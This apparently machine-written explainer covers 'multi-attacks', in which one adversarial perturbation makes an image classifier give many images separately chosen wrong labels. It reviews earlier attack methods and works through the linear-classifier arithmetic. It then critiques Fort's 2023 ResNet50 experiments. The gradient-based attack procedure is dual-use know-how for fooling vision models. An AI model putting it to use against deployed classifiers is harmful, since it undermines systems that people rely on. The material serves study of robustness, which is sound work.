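# Adversarial perturbations that send many images to many chosen labels

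## Adversarial perturbations, targets and what it means to share one

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tortoise" or "container ship". An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of changes to a picture's pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Attackers usually compute a new pattern for each picture. They can also compute a single pattern that, when added unchanged to many pictures, makes the classifier give each one a different label they chose in advance. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) did this with more than a hundred images at once and gave the technique its name.

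### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, or 3,072 numbers in total. Networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each image is a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number, and adding a perturbation moves the point.

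The network turns these numbers into one raw score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier assigns the label with the largest one (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier picks the label with the highest logit, however narrow the margin. An attacker who wants the label "tree" only has to raise the logit for "tree" above all the others.

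### Adversarial examples and their targets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image altered in this way. They framed the attack as a search for the shortest change r that makes the classifier assign a chosen label l to the altered image x + r, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to label a variety of pictures "ostrich". Each picture had its own perturbation, and the average distortion was about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

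The effect of a perturbation depends on the direction in which it moves the image, not only on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial distortions less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. They also found that adversarial examples made for one network could fool another, even one trained on different images, but the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across their pairs of MNIST models.

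The ostrich attack is targeted: the attacker chooses the label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner describe untargeted attacks as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every label and keeping the closest result. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so they report results for the easiest label, the hardest label and one drawn at random. Fort drew his targets at random.

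### Finding a perturbation by gradient descent

During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual attack also uses an optimiser to reduce a loss, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a targeted attack is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the target label. The loss is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9.

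The gradient of this loss shows how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights as well as its outputs.

In its crudest form the attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

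x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ loss(x, target))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, favoured the many-step version, projected gradient descent. It takes smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the permitted range if it has left. For an untargeted attack, they increase the loss for the correct label, whereas a targeted attack reduces the loss for the chosen label.

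A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested for that by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they grant that rare, better solutions may exist that such methods would not find. So although a successful attack proves that a perturbation exists, a failed one does not rule one out. Likewise, the largest number of images for which a search finds a shared perturbation is only a lower bound on how many one perturbation can handle.

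### Measuring its size

Two measures of perturbation size are common in this literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in some papers and from 0 to 255 in others, which is why limits often appear as fractions. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps.

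That figure is the usual limit, at least for small images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand attack, set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Their L2 limit for the two CIFAR datasets is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They take these limits from earlier researchers, who chose them so that a picture's true label should stay the same anywhere within the limit. A picture of a tortoise altered by 8/255 still shows a tortoise, so a classifier that labels it as anything else is wrong.

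A perturbation can stay within the limit for one norm and exceed the limit for the other. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. The same change to every value of a 224 by 224 image gives a length of about 12, because the image has more pixels. Comparisons of L2 lengths across resolutions therefore need care.

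Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm matches human eyesight exactly. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that RobustBench's standard set of attacks alters at 8/255, and it concludes that this limit is unrealistically strong. This suggests that 8/255 is a generous limit, though the detection results don't show how visible the changes are to a person. Fort describes the L-infinity norms of his perturbations as "pretty large" compared with 8/255, although the summary of his paper calls the perturbations small.

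### One perturbation for many images

Take a classifier, a fixed set of images X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, and a label for each, c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, which the attacker chooses freely. The problem is to find one perturbation P such that

the classifier labels Xᵢ + P as cᵢ, for every i from 1 to n.

The attacker adds the same P at the same strength to every image. Fort gives the example of making a classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. Different images may have the same target label.

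The search runs as before, except that the loss is now the average of the n cross-entropies and there is only one pattern to adjust. Each step follows the average of n gradients, and a step that brings the cat closer to "tree" may well take the house further from "dinosaur". With a single image the problem reduces to the ordinary targeted attack. What makes it harder for many images is that P cannot depend on which image it meets. If X₁ + P and X₂ + P come out with different labels, the difference has to come from the images themselves and from how the network responds to the same change at two different points in pixel space. (Two identical images could never receive different labels.)

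*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a better-known relative, the universal perturbation. It is also one pattern added to many images, but the requirement is different. For images drawn at random from some population, such as natural photographs, the perturbation must change the classifier's label with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and its norm must not exceed ξ, where the attacker chooses δ and ξ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern by going through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they compute the smallest additional change that would move the image across the nearest boundary between labels, add it to the pattern, and shrink the result back within the limit.

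Their version is untargeted, so any change of label counts as a success. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also describes a targeted version, in which the classifier must give most images one label t. Its scoring of targeted attacks excludes images that already belong to class t, since those would count as successes even if the perturbation had no effect.

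| Attack | Images | Label required | Patterns needed for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untargeted | one | any wrong label | 100 |
| Ordinary, targeted | one | one chosen label | 100 |
| Universal, untargeted | most of a population | any change of label | 1 |
| Universal, targeted | most of a population | one label common to all | 1 |
| Multi-attack | a fixed set of n | a separate chosen label for each | 1 |

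Even an untargeted universal perturbation tends to send images to the same few labels, whereas a multi-attack has to send each image to the label the attacker chose for it.

### Success on which images?

A perturbation that succeeds on the images used to make it may still fail on held-out images, just as a student who has memorized the answers to last year's exam may fail a new one.

Universal perturbations are meant to work on images that were not used to make them, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report success rates for both kinds of image. They made each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, and tested it on 50,000 others. On ResNet-152, a deep network of the time, the pattern changed the label of 85.4% of the images used to make it and 84.0% of the held-out ones. On GoogLeNet the rates were 80.8% and 78.9%. These small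 gaps mean that the pattern exploits something that photographs in general have in common when these networks process them. Even a pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of the held-out images on GoogLeNet.

Fort measures success on the images used to make P. With an arbitrary list of labels, he could measure little else, because a new image has no assigned label. Success on held-out images can be measured only if a rule also assigns labels to images the attacker has not seen, for instance that every bus should be classified as a teapot and every dog as a lamp. A perturbation that produced these labels on new buses and dogs would be evidence of regularities that run through whole classes. Success on an arbitrary list is evidence of how flexible the network's labelling is around those particular images, and the same perturbation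 may have no predictable effect on others.

### Other attacks called "multi-target"

A good deal of work on "multi-target" or "multi-targeted" attacks solves a different problem. *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator, a second neural network that takes an image and a target label and produces an altered image. One training loss pushes the attacked classifier's output toward the target label, and another keeps the altered image close to the original. Earlier generators could aim at only one label, so an attacker had to train 1,000 of them to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while this method needs only one.

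In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) replaced the target label with a target picture so that the generator could target classes absent from its training. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit for small images. When they targeted the other 800 classes, VGG19, the classifier used in training, gave the intended label to 62.9% of the altered images.

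These attackers use the same generator for every image, but it computes a new perturbation each time from the image and the target. To get a cat classified as a tree and a house as a dinosaur, the generator makes two patterns. We therefore can't tell from a success rate of 62.9% over thousands of such patterns whether any single pattern could cause two such misclassifications at once, which is what makes a multi-attack difficult.

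Custode and Iacca (2021), in *One run to attack them all*, come closer in one respect, because their perturbations are universal. They used a clonal selection algorithm, a search procedure modelled on the immune system, to find perturbations for several target classes in a single run. This saves computation, but the run still produces several patterns, each pushing images towards a different label.

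The name is also used for an attack on a single image. To test a classifier's defences more thoroughly, the MultiTargeted attack of *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) restarts projected gradient descent on the same image, aiming at a different wrong label each time. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any one wrong label.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity pose a problem that resembles Fort's, but with one image and many models instead of many images and one model. They ask whether a single small perturbation to the image can make each model return the label chosen for that model.

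## A linear classifier: why one shared change cannot assign labels freely

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. For an image x with d pixel values and C possible labels, the logits are

f(x) = Wx + b,

where W is a table of weights with one row per label and one column per pixel value, and b is a list of C constants called biases. Adding a perturbation P gives

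f(x + P) = Wx + b + WP.

The last term, WP, doesn't contain x, so P changes a given label's logit, such as the one for "tree", by the same amount on every image. This lets us work out on paper what a shared perturbation can do. The examples and counts below are illustrative arithmetic, not results from a published experiment.

### Two images that cannot swap labels

Suppose there are two labels, a and b, and two images with these logits:

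| | Logit for a | Logit for b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3 | 1 | a |
| Image 2 | 2 | 2.5 | b |

The attacker wants the images to swap labels. P adds s_a to each image's score for a and s_b to its score for b. Image 1 gets the label b only if 1 + s_b is greater than 3 + s_a, so s_b − s_a must be above 2. Image 2 gets the label a only if 2 + s_a is greater than 2.5 + s_b, so s_b − s_a must be below −0.5. No number is both above 2 and below −0.5, so no perturbation of any size achieves the swap.

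The attacker can still get both images labelled b (for example, with s_b − s_a = 3) or both labelled a (with −1), so three of the four possible lists of labels are achievable. More images can be ordered by how far the logit for a exceeds the logit for b, and a shared perturbation only moves the cut-off point in that order. For n images, there are n + 1 possible cut-off positions but 2ⁿ possible lists of labels, so with ten images the attacker can produce only 11 of the 1,024 lists.

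A linear classifier is still vulnerable to ordinary targeted attacks and to targeted universal perturbations. If some P raises the logit for "ostrich" relative to all the others, adding a large enough multiple of P makes the classifier label every image "ostrich". But one perturbation cannot give different images freely chosen labels when the classifier is linear, so we can learn something about a network's nonlinearity from a successful multi-attack that we cannot learn from an ordinary attack.

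### One assignment out of n!

With more labels the restriction gets tighter. Take Fort's cat, tortoise and house, and suppose that a linear classifier gives them these logits for the three target labels:

| | Tree | Plane | Dinosaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tortoise | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| House | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |

There are six ways to hand out the three labels, one to each image. Fort's choice (cat to tree, tortoise to plane, house to dinosaur) has a total logit of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The largest total, 7.5, belongs to a different assignment: cat to dinosaur, tortoise to plane, house to tree. This is the only one of the six that a shared perturbation can produce. Shifts of 0 for tree, 1.5 for plane and 3 for dinosaur do it, even though "dinosaur" started out as the cat's lowest logit of the three. (Adding the same large amount to all three shifts keeps every other label out of contention.)

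The proof takes a few lines. Write zᵢⱼ for the original logit of label j on image i, and sⱼ for the shift of label j. Suppose some perturbation gives each image i its own label σ(i). That label must win on image i, so

zᵢ,σ(i) + s_σ(i) > zᵢⱼ + sⱼ for every other label j.

Now take any rival assignment τ, which hands out the same n labels in a different order. Put j = τ(i) for each image and add up the n lines. (Where σ and τ agree on an image, the two sides are simply equal.) Every shift appears exactly once on each side, so the shifts cancel:

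Σ zᵢ,σ(i) > Σ zᵢ,τ(i).

The assignment that P produces must therefore have a larger total logit than every other assignment. At most one assignment can meet this condition, out of 120 for five images and five labels, or about 3.6 million for ten of each.

Economists know this result from the problem of dividing rent among flatmates. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) considers n tenants and n rooms, where a tenant's satisfaction with a room is its value to that tenant minus its rent. An arrangement is envy-free if no tenant would rather have another room at that room's rent. The tenants correspond to images and the rooms to labels. Cutting a room's rent makes it more attractive to every tenant by the same amount, just as WP shifts a label's score by the same amount for every image. The paper restates a well-known theorem that every envy-free arrangement maximises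 the total value, and that any assignment with the maximum total is envy-free under the same rents. Envy-free arrangements always exist in this setting, so some set of rents always makes the assignment with the largest total envy-free. The same holds for the classifier, barring exact ties, if P can produce any combination of shifts, which it generally can when there are more pixel values than labels.

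Fort's random targets could repeat labels. The proof still works if each label appears as many times in σ as in τ, so for any choice of how many of the n images get each of the C labels, at most one list is possible. For 100 images and 10 labels, there are about 4 × 10¹² ways to choose these counts and 10¹⁰⁰ lists. An attacker who picks a list at random therefore has practically no chance of picking one that a shared change can produce in a linear classifier.

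### Why nonlinearity is needed

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) make a closely related point in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They wanted one fixed pattern, which they call a program, to make a network perform a new task on every picture combined with it. They point out that in a linear model the program only adds a constant to the output. This changes the model's effective biases and can push the model towards one class or another, but it cannot change the weights that the model applies to the picture. They conclude that reprogramming requires nonlinear interactions between the program and the picture, which a deep network has.

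Stacking more linear layers would not help, because together they are equivalent to a single linear layer whose table of weights is the product of theirs. A network gets its nonlinearity from the functions it applies between layers. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The effect of a ReLU on a shared perturbation is easiest to see in terms of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output of a model changes with each pixel value at a given image. A linear classifier has the same Jacobian, W, at every image. In a neural network it varies from image to image. Suppose that the two images above still start with an a-minus-b score of 2 and −0.5, but that their scores now respond to different pixels of the perturbation P = (p₁, p₂):

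- Image 1: 2 − p₁
- Image 2: −0.5 + p₂

With P = (3, 1), the scores become −1 and 0.5, so image 1 is now labelled b and image 2 is labelled a. This swap was impossible with the linear classifier.

If each point in a plane represents a possible perturbation, each image has a line along which its score is zero. In a linear classifier all these lines are parallel, so n of them cut the plane into n + 1 strips, one for each position of the cut-off. If the images' Jacobians point in different directions, the lines cross. Two crossing lines make four regions, one for each possible pair of labels, so the attacker can produce any pair by choosing a point in the matching region.

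To reach every list of labels, the attacker needs gradients that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Jacobians that merely differ are not enough. For example, if the scores were 2 − p₁ and −0.5 + p₁, a change of p₁ = 3 would achieve the swap, but the lines would still be parallel and no perturbation could label both images b.

The rent problem changes similarly when tenants react differently to the same rise in rent. *Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division* (2018) allows each tenant's satisfaction with each room to fall at its own rate as the rent rises. If each of two tenants minds a rent increase on their own room more than the other tenant does, raising both rents can make them want to swap, even if the swap lowers the total value at the original rents.

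### How ReLUs make images respond differently

*Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix* (Wang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) describes a ReLU network as a collection of linear systems. An image makes some units positive and others negative. The negative units output zero, so one can delete their rows from the weight tables and multiply the rest into a single table. That table gives the network's exact output for the image and is also the Jacobian there. It stays the same in a small region around the image, where the same units are positive. Since each of the H units is either positive or not, the network has at most 2ᴴ such tables.

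A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is enough to produce the swap. Let its a-minus-b score be

2.5 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂),

with pixel values measured from mid-grey, so that they can be negative. Image 1 is (0.5, 2) and image 2 is (−4, −3). Adding P = (3, 1) to both gives:

| | Pixels | First unit | Second unit | a minus b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | off | 2 | a |
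| Image 1 + P | (3.5, 3) | 3.5 | off | −1 | b |
| Image 2 | (−4, −3) | off | 3 | −0.5 | b |
| Image 2 + P | (−1, −2) | off | 2 | 0.5 | a |

P changes the first unit's input by 3 on both images, but that unit is on only for image 1, so only image 1's score changes. Likewise, the second unit is on only for image 2 and passes the change only to that image's score. P shifts both images by the same amount, as in the linear case. Its effects on them first differ where a ReLU passes the shift for one image and blocks it for the other.

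*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem about reprogramming. The theorem concerns networks with d inputs, random weights and one hidden layer of k ReLUs. Adding a pattern p to the input gives the hidden units a list of biases, Wp, where W now holds the first-layer weights. If k is no larger than d, the k weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1, so any list of biases can be produced by some p. Englert and Lazić choose a p that leaves units helpful to the new task unchanged and gives the others a negative bias, which reduces their contribution to the output. Under some further conditions on the network and the task, they prove that the expected accuracy on a simple two-class problem can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Their result doesn't cover arbitrary lists of labels, but the argument also relies on having at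 least as many inputs as quantities the attacker must control.

### Counting the constraints

For the multi-attack the comparison goes as follows. On each image the target's logit has to exceed C − 1 others, which makes n(C − 1) conditions in total. If P is small enough for every image to keep its own Jacobian, each condition takes the form

m + g · P > 0,

where m is the target's current lead over one other label (usually negative at first for at least one of them) and g is the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixel values. If all n(C − 1) gradients are linearly independent, the attacker can set every lead separately. In particular, some P makes every one of them equal to 1, and then every image has its target label. The same holds for any other choice of targets, because the gradients for a new target are just differences of the old ones.

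A space with d dimensions can't hold more than d linearly independent gradients. So the argument requires

n(C − 1) ≤ d.

| Pixel values d | Labels C | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels) | 10 | 341 |
| 3,072 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels) | 10 | 16,725 |
| 150,528 | 1,000 | 150 |

The last row describes the ImageNet classifier that Fort attacked at full resolution. The figure of 150 is close to the batch size of about 160 images at which his search still succeeded completely.

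The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the attacker only needs each lead to be positive. With three images, two labels and two pixels, there are three requirements but only two dimensions, so the condition isn't met. But three lines that cross at three different points divide a plane into seven regions, so the attacker can still reach seven of the eight possible lists of labels. This share falls quickly as images are added, since ten such lines make only 56 regions for 1,024 lists. With 1,000 labels, many of the requirements may be easy to meet, because a typical image has many labels whose logits are too low to compete with the target.

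### How far the count can be trusted

The count depends on P being small. In the two-pixel network above, P = (3, 1) switches no unit on or off, so the linear formulas are exact. P = (5, 1) switches on the first unit for image 2, so the score stays at −0.5 and the swap fails, whereas the formulas give a score of 0.5 and the label a. Fort's perturbations were large, and a deep network has many units that can switch, so the Jacobians at the original images may be a poor guide to what happened at the end of his search. Switching could also help the attacker by allowing combinations that the original Jacobians rule out.

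Independence is also an assumption, and a network can violate it. If the last hidden layer has fewer than C − 1 units, all the logits are weighted sums of those few numbers, so the gradients for even a single image are linearly dependent. Nearly dependent gradients are also a problem because they make the required perturbation large. Suppose the two scores were 2 + p₁ and −0.5 + p₁ + 0.01p₂. The gradients are independent, so the swap is possible in principle, but p₂ would have to exceed 250, and the linear approximation would probably fail long before that.

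Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that gradients at different images overlap considerably. For one output at a time, they stacked the gradients at 10,000 images into a table and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the gradients spread out along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If only one value were above zero, the network would be linear for that output. If all were equal, the gradients would spread evenly in every direction. On CIFAR-10 the values fell off steeply. For a four-layer network without convolutions, the largest tenth averaged only about 7% of the top value, and Wang and colleagues treat the rest as probably noise. The spread was wider in deeper networks, and much wider in convolutional ones, which include Fort's classifiers. These networks were small by later standards, so the figures can't be applied to an ImageNet classifier, but they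 give a reason to doubt that all d dimensions are equally useful to an attacker.

Fort tested how different the images need to be. He took 64 copies of one image, added separate random noise to each, and looked for a shared perturbation that would send them to 64 randomly chosen labels. With very little noise the search failed, as expected for images with nearly the same logits and Jacobian. When the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, the copies were as easy to attack as 64 unrelated images. At that level, the noise alone reduced the probability of the original label to almost zero.

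## One perturbation, hundreds of images: the 2023 multi-attack experiment

In theory, a linear classifier gives an attacker almost no freedom to assign labels, but a network with ReLUs could give a great deal. Fort tested how much freedom a trained network allows in practice on a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network that had already learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. He took batches of up to 1,024 images, drew a random target label for each image, and searched for one perturbation P that would make the network assign every image its target label. With batches of about 160 images or fewer, the search succeeded for every image.

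His illustration uses five images. Before the attack, the network labels them dugong, sorrel (a chestnut horse), airliner, hartebeest and terrier. With the same P added to all five, the network labels them coffeepot, steel drum, monitor, aircraft carrier and cliff dwelling.

### How the search works

At each step, Fort adds the current P to all n images, runs the results through the network and computes the cross-entropy between each output and that image's target label. He averages these into one loss,

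L = (1/n) Σ CE(f(Xᵢ + P), cᵢ),

where f is the network and CE the cross-entropy. He then computes the gradient of L with respect to P and uses it to update P. (The paper prints this loss with f(Xᵢ) in place of f(Xᵢ + P). Read literally, that would make the loss a constant that no change to P could lower. It is evidently a slip, because the formula for the update does include P.)

Plain gradient descent would multiply the gradient by a fixed number, called the learning rate, and subtract the result from P. Fort used Adam, a standard optimiser that also tracks how large each pixel value's gradient has been and rescales the step accordingly. As long as a value's gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves that value by roughly the learning rate at every step, even if the gradient is tiny. Fort set the learning rate to 0.01 and describes the choice as arbitrary.

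The rescaling helps because averaging over many images shrinks the gradient. Suppose that 160 images have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Their average is 1/√160, or about 8%, as long as each gradient, but a small step against it still lowers the loss on all 160 images at once. A step that lowers the loss on one image raises it on another only to the extent that their gradients point in opposing directions, and a space of 150,528 dimensions has plenty of room for 160 directions that don't. Fort did not report the angles between his gradients, but the overlap that Wang and colleagues measured in smaller networks suggests that real gradients are some way from perpendicular.

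Fort calls this procedure the simplest method available. He mentions the fast gradient sign method as a more robust alternative, but found that the plain gradient worked well enough. He set no limit on the size of P. All the experiments ran on a single A100 graphics processor in a matter of hours.

### Batches of 96 to 1,024 images

To test how many images one perturbation can handle, Fort ran the search for 200 steps on eight batch sizes: 96, 128, 160, 192, 224, 256, 512 and 1,024. The images came from CIFAR-10, enlarged to the 224 by 224 pixels that the network expects. In the three smallest batches, every image received its target label. In batches of 192 or more, some images did not, although larger batches produced more successes in total. In a longer run of 1,000 steps on 1,024 images, 483 received their target labels.

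There are 1,000¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸⁰, possible lists of labels for 160 images. Fort drew one at random, and the search found a perturbation, P, that produced it. A random list contains about 148 different labels on average, so P can't have succeeded by pushing most of the images towards a few labels, which is what untargeted universal perturbations tend to do. If the classifier were linear, almost no randomly drawn list could be produced by a single perturbation.

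The limit of 160 images is approximate, because Fort tested no size between 160 and 192 and reports no repeat runs with other images for this comparison. The search was also short, at 200 steps, so larger batches might have reached 100% with more steps or a better optimiser.

### Why 483 is not the number an attacker can choose freely

One perturbation converted 483 of 1,024 images, so it seems odd that the search couldn't convert all of a batch of 192. Fort points to two flaws in his procedure that help explain this.

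The search keeps working on an image after it has its target label. Raising the target's logit lowers the image's cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the target, so the image's influence on the search fades only as p approaches 1. The rate is 0.999 for an image with p = 0.001, and it is still 0.4 for an image that already has its target label with p = 0.6, though the attacker has nothing more to gain there. With 1,000 labels, a target can be the most probable label even at p = 0.1, where the rate is 0.9 and the converted image influences the next step almost as much as an unconverted one.

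One remedy would be a loss that drops to zero for an image once its target label leads by some margin, so that P could change to suit the images that still fall short. Fort does not report trying such a loss, so his counts are probably lower than a better-designed search would give.

The other flaw has the opposite effect. When a batch is too large to convert completely, the search can lower the average loss by converting the easy images and leaving the rest. An image might be easy because the network has low confidence in its original label, or because its randomly chosen target label is close by. Fort concedes that his counts may therefore overestimate how many images one perturbation can convert without any failures.

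An attacker who has to convert every image on a given list can manage about 160. Reaching 483 means accepting whichever images turn out to be easiest, without knowing in advance which ones they will be. A simple follow-up would be to run the attack again on the 541 images in the large batch that weren't converted. If far fewer than half of them were converted this time, the first 483 must have been unusually easy. Fort doesn't report such a run, but he suggests studying the resistant images in the hope that they would point towards new defences.

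### More pixels, more images

Fort repeated the 1,024-image attack at five resolutions. He resized each CIFAR-10 image to the chosen resolution, added a perturbation P of the same resolution, and rescaled the result to 224 by 224 for the network. The table below gives the counts after 1,000 steps. Its last column gives the largest n that meets the condition from the linear approximation, n(C − 1) ≤ d.

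| Resolution | Values in P (d) | Images converted, of 1,024 | Share | Largest n from the linear count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 6 ± 1 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 51 ± 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 148 ± 2 | 14% | 9 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 328 ± 7 | 32% | 37 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 483 ± 5 | 47% | 150 |

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging them adds no detail. The last four rows use essentially the same photographs and network but differ in the size of P, which has about 49 times as many adjustable values at 224 by 224 as at 32 by 32. Comparing these rows is therefore a fairly clean test of what the attacker gains from having more values to adjust.

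Lowering the resolution of P also makes it smoother, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of having fewer values. A 32 by 32 pattern can't contain fine texture once it is rescaled to 224 by 224. If the network is particularly sensitive to fine texture, the low-resolution attacks are weakened by its absence as well as by having fewer values. Fort could have separated the two effects by letting the attacker adjust only a random subset of the pixels at full resolution, but he reports no such test on images.

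The 16 by 16 result is hardly a multi-attack. In a random list of 1,024 targets drawn from 1,000 labels, the most common label usually appears five or six times. A perturbation that made the network give every image that label would therefore score five or six, about the same as Fort's. Even a linear classifier could be made to give every image the same label. The score of 51 at 32 by 32 is well above this baseline.

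The number of converted images clearly rises with resolution, but five points from one network can't establish the form of the curve, particularly as each count mixes easy and hard images and depends on the length of the search. Fort judged from the graph, "by visual inspection alone", that the number rises linearly with the logarithm of the resolution, which would mean that every doubling of the resolution adds the same number of images. In his figures, doubling from 16 to 32 adds 45 images, from 56 to 112 adds 180, and from 112 to 224 adds 155. The points lie near a straight line only in the upper part of the range, and they miss it by much more than the margins of error in the table.

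The table also suggests that the linear count's closeness to 160, the batch size that Fort's search could convert completely at full resolution, is probably an accident. At lower resolutions the linear count is far below the attack's results. It gives 3 at 32 by 32, where one perturbation converted 51 images, and 9 at 56 by 56, where one converted 148. Those were the easier images in a large batch, which makes the attack look stronger, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about sixteen times. The larger results don't contradict the linear count, which is only a sufficient condition, but they do show that the attacker has more freedom than the linear argument can guarantee.

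### Noise works as well as photographs

Universal perturbations rely on something that photographs have in common. To test whether multi-attacks also depend on the images being photographs, Fort replaced them with random noise of the same mean and standard deviation. He attacked 1,024 noise images at 224 by 224 for 200 steps, in two runs, and compared them with two runs on real images. The comparison, again made by eye, showed the number of successes rising in much the same way for noise and real images, whether plotted against the number of steps or the size of P.

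The attack therefore works even when the images show nothing. The network never learned to label noise, which has no correct label, yet the labels it gives to noise are as easy to rearrange as those it gives to real images. So P probably doesn't work by adding or removing recognisable features, such as erasing a horse's legs and drawing a coffeepot's handle. The result fits better with the idea that the network's labels vary a great deal from place to place in pixel space, around almost any kind of point. Fort used that idea to estimate how many class regions surround an image.

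ImageNet networks normally receive sharp photographs, whereas enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are blurry. The network may have been unsure about these pictures and therefore unusually easy to attack. Noise isn't blurred and gave equivalent results, so blur itself is unlikely to explain the attack's success. But the network may be just as unsure about noise. The obvious control would be a large batch of ImageNet photographs that the network labels correctly and with confidence, and Fort doesn't report one.

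In the experiment with 64 noisy copies of one image, Fort searched for only 20 steps, and the results were similar at resolutions of 16, 32, 64 and 112. The copies became as easy to attack as separate images only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, which is very heavy noise.

Noise that heavy wipes out the original label, so the network no longer classified the 64 copies as the same thing. The result therefore doesn't show that one perturbation can freely assign labels to 64 pictures that the network classifies alike and that differ only by slight noise. The results at the low end of the noise scale suggest that it can't, although a search of 20 steps is too short to rule it out.

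### How small is "small"?

Fort concedes that the perturbations have large L-infinity norms compared with the usual limit of 8/255, even at the higher resolutions, where the norms are smaller. The summary of his paper nevertheless calls the perturbations small.

The plots give a rough idea of how large the perturbations were. For the 200-step attacks on 224 by 224 images, the axis for the L-infinity norm runs to 120 out of 255, which is 15 times the usual limit. For the longer runs at different resolutions, it runs to 400 out of 255. The largest possible change between two valid images is 255, the step from black to white. If the curves come near the end of that axis, some of the low-resolution perturbations took pixels outside the range an image file can store.

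The L-infinity norm may exaggerate the problem, because it records only the single largest change. Fort also gives the L2 norm, divided by the L2 norm of an all-white image. This ratio equals the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as a fraction of the full range, so it can be compared across resolutions. Changing every value by the usual limit of 8/255 gives a ratio of 0.03. The axis for the 200-step attacks runs to 0.07, or about 18/255, and the axis for the 1,000-step attacks runs to 0.25, or about 64/255. These figures are only the limits of the axes, but plots like these usually end close to where the data end. If these do too, the typical change to a pixel in the 200-step attacks was about twice the usual limit, and the 483 conversions may have needed considerably larger changes.

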